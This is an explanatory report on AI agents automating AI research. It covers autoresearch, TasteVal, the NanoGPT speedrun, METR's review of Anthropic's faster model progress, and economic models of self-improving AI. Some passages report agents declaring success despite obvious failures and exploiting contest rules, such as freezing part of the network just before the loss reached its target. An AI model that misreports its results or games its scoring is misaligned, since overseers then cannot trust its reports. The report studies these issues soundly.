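*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system of the same name, released that year by the Japanese company Sakana AI, that generates ideas, plans and runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews the result. People gave it starting code in three areas: image-generating models, small language models and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The system could produce a paper for less than $15. The papers reported small experiments, including several on very simple artificial data, and no one had tested the resulting ideas in a large model.

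Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a narrower approach in March 2026 with autoresearch. An AI agent edits one file of about 630 lines, which contains the code for a small language model and its training. After each edit, the agent trains the model for five minutes, then keeps the change if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise. Karpathy wrote the agent's instructions, and the agent cannot edit the code that prepares the data.

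VentureBeat reports that one overnight run of 126 experiments cut the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in a longer run, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these also worked on a somewhat larger model, cutting its training time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, although both models were tiny by current standards.

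Most of the changes adjusted settings. The website Garry's List published a list of the 15 changes that the agent kept in an 83-experiment session. Several changed learning rates, and others changed the length of text available to some layers or halved the amount of data in each training step. Using less data per step lets the program fit more steps into five minutes, which may matter less in a run that lasts for months.

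Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated machine learning, which companies had used for years. He replied that the older architecture searches were useless by comparison, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. The agent does have more freedom, but the changes it kept closely resemble what an ordinary sweep over settings might find. A fair test would give both methods the same compute, as Li and Talwalkar did when they compared architecture search with random search.

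Karpathy expects every leading company to use swarms of agents that tune small models and test the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. He acknowledges that "it's a lot more complex at scale of course", but considers the remaining work engineering.

The goal in Autoresearch is to improve one number. Agents have had more trouble with projects in which they must also decide what would count as a worthwhile result. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to produce four machine learning papers with a chain of six AI agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper accepted by a venue that required AI systems as first authors. The agents fell back on methods common in their training data, drifted from the plan when the code became difficult, and lost track of earlier decisions. They also declared success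 despite obvious failures, lacked specialised knowledge and designed weak experiments. Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but later studies found similar problems.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents with large budgets did the engineering without help, including debugging and running experiments on GPUs. Experts found the agents' initial hypotheses interesting, but the agents struggled to think of a new approach when experiments refuted those hypotheses. None of their papers reached the standard of a top conference. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) identified 45 kinds of failure across 100 research tasks. One kind, a failure in how agents checked their own work, appeared in 82.5% of the cases analysed.

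### How the search depends on scale

All these systems need a capable language model to make the proposals, and such models are products of scaling. When Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve only one small model, it did worse on matrix multiplication for the same compute budget. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, while FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, used small models and needed millions.

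The best closed models are not always necessary. *CodeEvolve* (2025) used open-weight models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. These were algorithm and optimisation problems with exact scores, where a weaker model can make up for bad ideas by testing more ideas. That is harder when each test requires training a network. Open-weight models also took a great deal of compute to train, even though anyone can now download them.

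A language model that proposes better designs may reduce the number of trials without reducing the compute they use. Each small training run in ASI-Arch took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (using the approximation C ≈ 6ND), and all 1,773 took about 2 × 10²⁰. The later search with GPT-6 Astra had only 80 rounds, but each full trial took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, for a total of up to 1.1 × 10²¹. It tried less than a twentieth as many designs but used up to about five times as much compute, because its researchers chose larger and more informative trials. These totals exclude the compute used to run the language models themselves.

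Trials at a scale relevant to leading models would need far more compute. A training run the size of Chinchilla's takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Testing a thousand architectures at that size would therefore use slightly more compute than Grok 4's entire training, and the best one might still lose its advantage when scaled up a thousandfold. Better proposals, early stopping and predictions from smaller runs can reduce the compute needed.

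Timing a piece of chip code takes far less compute than testing a new architecture, and the result applies directly to the full-sized system. This is probably why AlphaEvolve's improvements to code and scheduling reached production while AI-designed architectures mostly remained in small experiments. The faster code also made each Gemini training run cheaper, so in this case automated design helped Google to scale.

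## Tests of AI agents against human researchers

Researchers compared the results of systems such as ASI-Arch with earlier human designs, which had taken unknown amounts of time and compute. A direct test gives AI systems and people the same problem, budget and scoring. In 2026 the best models beat experts on some tasks that could be scored quickly and automatically, but did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

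METR's November 2026 capability report covers the widest range of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

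The human times are a weak point in such comparisons, because METR's original method averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler calculates that including failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%, since the tasks would then count as harder for people. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but the published data are not enough to check this.

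### Choosing which experiments to run

AI research involves deciding which experiments are worth running and carrying them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the ability to choose experiments separately from the ability to carry them out. The person or model taking the test only describes experiments and interprets the results. The same coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results for every participant.

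Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models cannot be trained on them, but they published an unused example. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's loss, with each language weighted equally, even though the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how many times to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter the rest and which of these questions to test first.

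The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two tried each task, after 4–16 paid hours of reading about the field, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. People and models both had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total. The comparison favours the humans because the baseline was the best human attempt on each task, whereas a model's result was the average of six attempts.

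The main measure is a multiplier for how much less compute a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

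Final scores have risen much more slowly. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert's solution scores 1, the leading models' scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be right, because progress usually slows during an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few per cent, a slightly better model can match the expert's final score in half the time. The multiplier can therefore make a small lead in quality look large, though it still matters to a company short of experimental compute.

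The models won without inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 of the submissions that the models had chosen as final. All of them tuned, combined or modified known methods, and none had a component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent new methods either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours of computing probably leaves little room for invention, so the test provides little evidence about whether models are worse than people at inventing methods.

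The experts handled uncertainty better. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

Having a clear score also seems to help the models a lot. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts in the baseline could see their scores.

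### The NanoGPT speedrun

TasteVal's tasks were new to everyone who tried them, but researchers at AI companies mostly try to improve training code that skilled people have already worked on for years. The NanoGPT speedrun is a small public version of that problem. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text as quickly as possible. They can change the architecture, the optimiser and the low-level code.

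In an April note on the contest, METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Most of this 31-fold speed-up came from fairly ordinary work, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting settings. The changes METR classed as shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21 on their own. But the contest also produced the Muon optimiser, which developers later used to train Kimi K2.

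Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as deep, although one system found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. The AI records looked much like a random sample of recent human records. They are hard to interpret because nobody has disclosed how much the human partners contributed, how much compute the systems used or how many attempts failed.

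In July, METR (2026) ran its own agents on the problem and proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the model's estimates to match the contributors'. The result was about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

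Six AI models then each started from a March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing and their own running costs. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At the rate METR estimated for human researchers, $10,000 of labour would have made it about 4% faster.

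The horizons depend heavily on that rate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it has probably underestimated the cost of the human work, because its estimate leaves out much of the time people spend reading, thinking and talking to each other. One contributor put this background work at about 500 hours over the year. The agents' costs could probably be cut too, because experiments made up 70–90% of most bills and many of those experiments were wasteful. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have led to a much larger speed-up, and one human contributor said progress in the contest was limited by ideas rather than compute.

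The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth adopting. They liked some of the changes, especially GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some of the other changes exploited the rules, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached the target.

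These results are compatible with TasteVal. METR notes that in tests from 2024 and 2025, agents beat people on small budgets and lost to them on large ones, as one would expect if agents quickly find the easier improvements and then run out. TasteVal gave models a fresh problem and a small budget, whereas in the speedrun people had already found most of the easy improvements.

The July results are also out of date because, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, METR did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5. The AI company Prime Intellect has tested some of these models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, and Fable 5 closed 82% after almost nine days of work.

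Agents have set records on that version too, but the compute was expensive. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better one needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. The runs took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Even at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for the older H100, that would cost $35,000. METR estimates that a 2% gain from human labour costs about $5,000, although its estimate is for gains in training time, not steps. In Prime Intellect's later comparison, the human record was 2,600 steps, far fewer than the agents had needed in May.

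### Judging decisions and proposals

Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. The model's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. These results depend on which decisions were compared, because a model can more easily beat a human choice known to have turned out badly than a typical one. A sample with many such bad choices would overstate how often the model would improve on a researcher's everyday decisions.

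Models have done worse at choosing between research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident about which one they preferred. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

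With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The test also measures only agreement with people, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. That seems unlikely to explain a result this close to chance, but it limits how well the test could measure a very strong model. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring actual results, which is possible only because its experiments are small and quick.

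METR's November report also included judgement tasks. Models failed to design any AI evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### What quick scores leave out

A quick automatic score helps AI agents because developers can give models extensive practice on similar tasks through reinforcement learning, and because an agent can try many more ideas than a person would. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its speedrun solution, most of them combinations of a few settings.

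Such scores can also leave out what matters to the people who would use the work. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench.

These tasks are very different from the decisions that cost AI companies the most money. TasteVal usually scores a submission in under ten minutes, and each experiment runs on a single chip. METR points out that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether a new pretraining method works on a leading model. Researchers also have to decide which problem to work on, whereas TasteVal supplies it. Giving people and AI systems enough large experiments to compare them properly would be very expensive, so there is little direct evidence about which would do better.

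Models also seem to be catching up on less clearly defined work. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks as well as on checkable ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, Opus 5.0's multiplier was still more than nine times that of the older Opus 4.5. Hiding it cut both models' multipliers by a similar proportion, so the result doesn't suggest that progress is slower without a visible score. Models' submissions have also become a little more inventive. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of any model's submissions modified a known method, but such submissions have since become more common.

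The gap is closing more slowly in predicting the results of experiments, a skill that would matter a great deal for large ones. A researcher who can tell in advance that an idea will fail doesn't need to use compute to test it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models had closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it by about October 2030. That forecast is for small experiments, and predicting whether a method will still work at a thousand times the scale is probably harder.

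## Evidence from inside AI companies

Tests such as TasteVal measure what AI agents can do on a set problem, but not whether the companies that use them make faster progress. Measuring that requires data on unreleased models, staff and computing, most of which companies keep secret. METR got unusually broad access to such data at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. But people were still directing the research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

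### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens for the work. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team did not try the unreleased models itself.

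The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI dates an earlier industry-wide acceleration to around March 2024, so this seems to be a further acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including them also made it harder to believe that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate, as the released models alone could suggest. In the spring, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had considered a one-off increase in model size one of the most likely explanations. Mythos cost about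 five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger, and Anthropic could not keep enlarging its models at that rate. This explanation was reasonable at the time, but progress then stayed fast.

The confidence interval covers only errors in each model's score, and leaves out the uncertainty in METR's assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look more dramatic. Most of the METR team settled on a doubling, partly because of the redacted evidence, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and its link to broader ability is uncertain.

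When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors' models could distort the estimate. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right. Even 1.4 would be a substantial acceleration for a company that was already improving its models quickly.

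### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed to progress, but it kept growing at no more than roughly its earlier pace, so something else must account for the extra progress.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add another threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is a 225-fold gain. If compute still grows only fivefold, methods have to improve 45-fold. Their share of progress, on a logarithmic scale, rises from 41% to 70%. These growth rates are rough figures for the industry, not Anthropic's own, and the calculation assumes that the index rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. Still, it shows that a doubling of overall progress requires much more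 than a doubling in the pace at which methods improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In the example above, it is about 3.5 times. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of it came from AI.

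Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". So the assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up design, but people were still the designers.

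### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that they could help other developers go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot see the reasons for the 80% guess, which is the most important figure for judging automated design.

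METR kept control of its conclusions, but it depends on companies for future access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research also rose over the year. In April, it put the effect well short of a doubling. In August, its public risk report said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, but according to Brinsa the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's warning threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section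 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic later wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic has published more about its programming than about its research. Its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that its models wrote or helped to write a similar share of its code.

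Neither measure shows how much faster the research goes. An engineer who specifies every function and has Claude write it produces the same share of AI-written code as one who lets Claude decide what to build. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but without Claude the company would presumably have left the errors unfixed.

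Faster coding also shifts the delay to other parts of a project. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. This limit already affects Anthropic, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without any AI, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, staff voting in informal Slack polls put the average gain from the best internal model at about 12-fold. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence.

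There are good reasons to discount such answers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release.

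### The trial in which developers felt faster

The best-known evidence against trusting self-reports is an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

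That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR's later work suggests a speedup instead. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first study, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect.

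METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too.

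The two studies show that developers can be wrong about even the direction of an effect. They do not show that this is true of Anthropic's researchers now, who use much better models and have far more practice with them. Technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey reported an average gain of about twofold, while Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in March. Anthropic's staff may gain more because they have newer models and can use them heavily, or enthusiasm may lead them to overestimate their gains.

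### From faster coding to faster progress

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, avoids relying on people's impressions by starting from the eightfold increase in code. In the simplest version of his calculation, a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as thinking and planning:

research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. The result changes little if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than this formula assumes, because researchers choose how to divide their time and the eightfold increase already reflects that choice.

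The eightfold figure is the weakest point. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the true increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives a gain of about two. Researchers might also write barely useful code because doing so is now easy and fun. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which other people at METR dispute.

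These figures measure different things, so they should not all agree:

| What people measured or estimated | Period | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Anthropic researchers' own output, by their estimate | March 2026 | 4 |
| The same, in informal Slack polls of staff | October 2026 | 12 |
| Technical workers' own output, by their estimate | May 2026 | 2 |
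| Research output per person at Anthropic, inferred from code | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | Year to October 2026 | 1.9 |

A company's research depends on compute for experiments as well as on researchers, so making researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research by about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace of research would require making them 3.5 times as productive.

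Cotra puts the productivity gain needed by October higher, at roughly tenfold. Better methods supply only part of progress, so doubling the overall pace means finding them two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of that speedup, a factor of four to nine. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which raises the requirement further.

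That is close to the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls, but neither number is reliable, so the agreement may be a coincidence. It is also far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which covers only coding and dates from a few months earlier. AI may have helped a lot with other work since then. Alternatively, AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or Anthropic's models may have improved less than the benchmarks suggest.

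### Where the compute goes

How much a company gains from faster researchers depends partly on how it uses its chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. The estimate covers only one company, before AI agents did much research. No comparable outside figure exists for Anthropic. METR had planned to check a different split at Anthropic, between compute for capabilities and compute for safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

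If the estimate is about right, companies already use far more compute to look for good designs than for the large final runs that people associate with scaling. Some of the experiments presumably test how to train larger models, so the two purposes overlap. But a new data centre lets a company both train a bigger model and try more ideas, whether those ideas come from people or AI systems.

The split also limits how much a company can gain by moving compute between experiments and final training runs. If OpenAI had given up all its experiments, it could have made its final runs at most ten times larger, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the recent rate of fivefold per year. Giving up its final runs would have freed enough compute for only about 11% more experiments. A company that wants to run many more experiments therefore needs more chips, or experiments that use less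 compute.

AI agents now also use the same chips to read, reason and write code. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running models to write code for its own staff) had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it started at 1% or less, and it may still be fairly small. If it keeps growing, agents will compete for chips with the experiments they propose.

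According to Anthropic's essay, writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, but they still take compute, which determines how many experiments the company can run at once. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### Discoveries in public

If AI makes people much better at improving algorithms, the effect might also appear in public records. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026) looked for changes in pace in every suitable data series its researchers could find, up to August. The clearest change was in software security. People reported 36 vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, in the first half of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found that harder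 to measure.

The seven series METR examined showed no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress. They included two contests for training models quickly (the NanoGPT speedrun and one for image classifiers), the chess program Stockfish and a commercial program for solving optimisation problems. AI systems had contributed to both contests. In the image contest, an AI system cut the record training time by about 23%, but earlier records had brought gains of that size without AI. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently.

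METR calls this a puzzle because many companies report that AI improves their algorithms. OpenAI, for example, said that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that predicts a larger model's next tokens to save time. OpenAI said the resulting changes made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

One explanation is that companies can spend far more on running agents than the volunteers who enter speedruns. Another is that companies have strong reasons to keep better training methods secret. Outsiders may also get less help from the same models. For example, Anthropic restricts Claude Fable 5's help with some of the work of developing leading language models, such as building pretraining pipelines. A doubling that began within the past year would also be hard to see in records that change only a few times a year.

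## Economic models of AI systems improving AI

Anthropic's progress sped up while its supply of compute kept growing, so its record can't show whether AI systems could keep speeding up research with a fixed number of chips. Economists have tried to answer this question by modeling how research responds to its inputs. The most direct calculation so far suggests that the feedback from AI improving AI is currently too weak to sustain itself. But that result depends on quantities that only AI companies could measure, and on whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, which is still disputed.

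Self-sustaining acceleration, the outcome of interest in these models, is AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues show that even if AI systems did all the research, progress could still slow down if each improvement were enough harder to find than the last. Their result contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

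### The simplest loop

The models describe each link in the research process with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, four times the input gives twice the output.

Cunningham and colleagues start with economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In it, how fast algorithmic efficiency improves depends on the number of researchers and the efficiency already reached. Past discoveries can make the next one easier, by providing tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas.

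If the number of researchers stays fixed and the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to the current level of efficiency is 0.5, the researchers will add twice as much efficiency each year once efficiency has quadrupled. That is half as much relative to the new level, so a growth rate of 40% a year would fall to 20%. The growth rate would stay constant if the elasticity were exactly 1, and rise if it were above 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found that past improvements don't speed up further improvement enough to sustain steady growth without more researchers.

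### Adding AI systems to the loop

AI research has another loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems help find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its elasticities. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%, the strength is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Adding the 0.5 from past discoveries gives 0.9, so progress still slows, but more gradually. If AI systems became more useful and the second elasticity rose to 0.75, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

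Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into three terms that are easier to compare with data:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Research effort combines human labor, AI labor and experimental compute. The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

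### Working the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research from historical growth rates. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and that research effort has too, because staff and computing have both grown at roughly that rate. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

For the third term, they use 6.5, which comes from comparing models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each 1% of extra effective compute adds about 0.065 points, and a tenfold increase adds 15. One more point therefore takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If the return to research is 1, the loop can pay for its own next step only if that extra point also raises research effort by about 15%:

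1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research effort by 15%.

The hardest term to measure is how much research effort actually grows with each point of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's researchers said that AI let them produce four times as much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, a little over half the threshold of 1. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to grow about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

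Even the 9% is probably too high. The researchers were estimating their own productivity, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Their work is only one part of research effort, so making them four times as productive doesn't quadruple total effort. The calculation also assumes that AI gave no help in February 2025, because the evidence from that time was inconclusive. If AI already helped a little, the later rise was smaller.

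However, the recent rate could be higher than the average over all 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they expect the response to keep growing. If productivity rose 1.2-fold over the first eight points and 3.3-fold over the last eight, the total would still be fourfold, but the recent rate would be 15% per point, right at the threshold.

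The threshold also moves with the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps the other assumptions the same, including research effort that triples each year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required rise in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (value used in the calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
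| 10× (Epoch AI's estimate for all training) | 2.1 | 7% |

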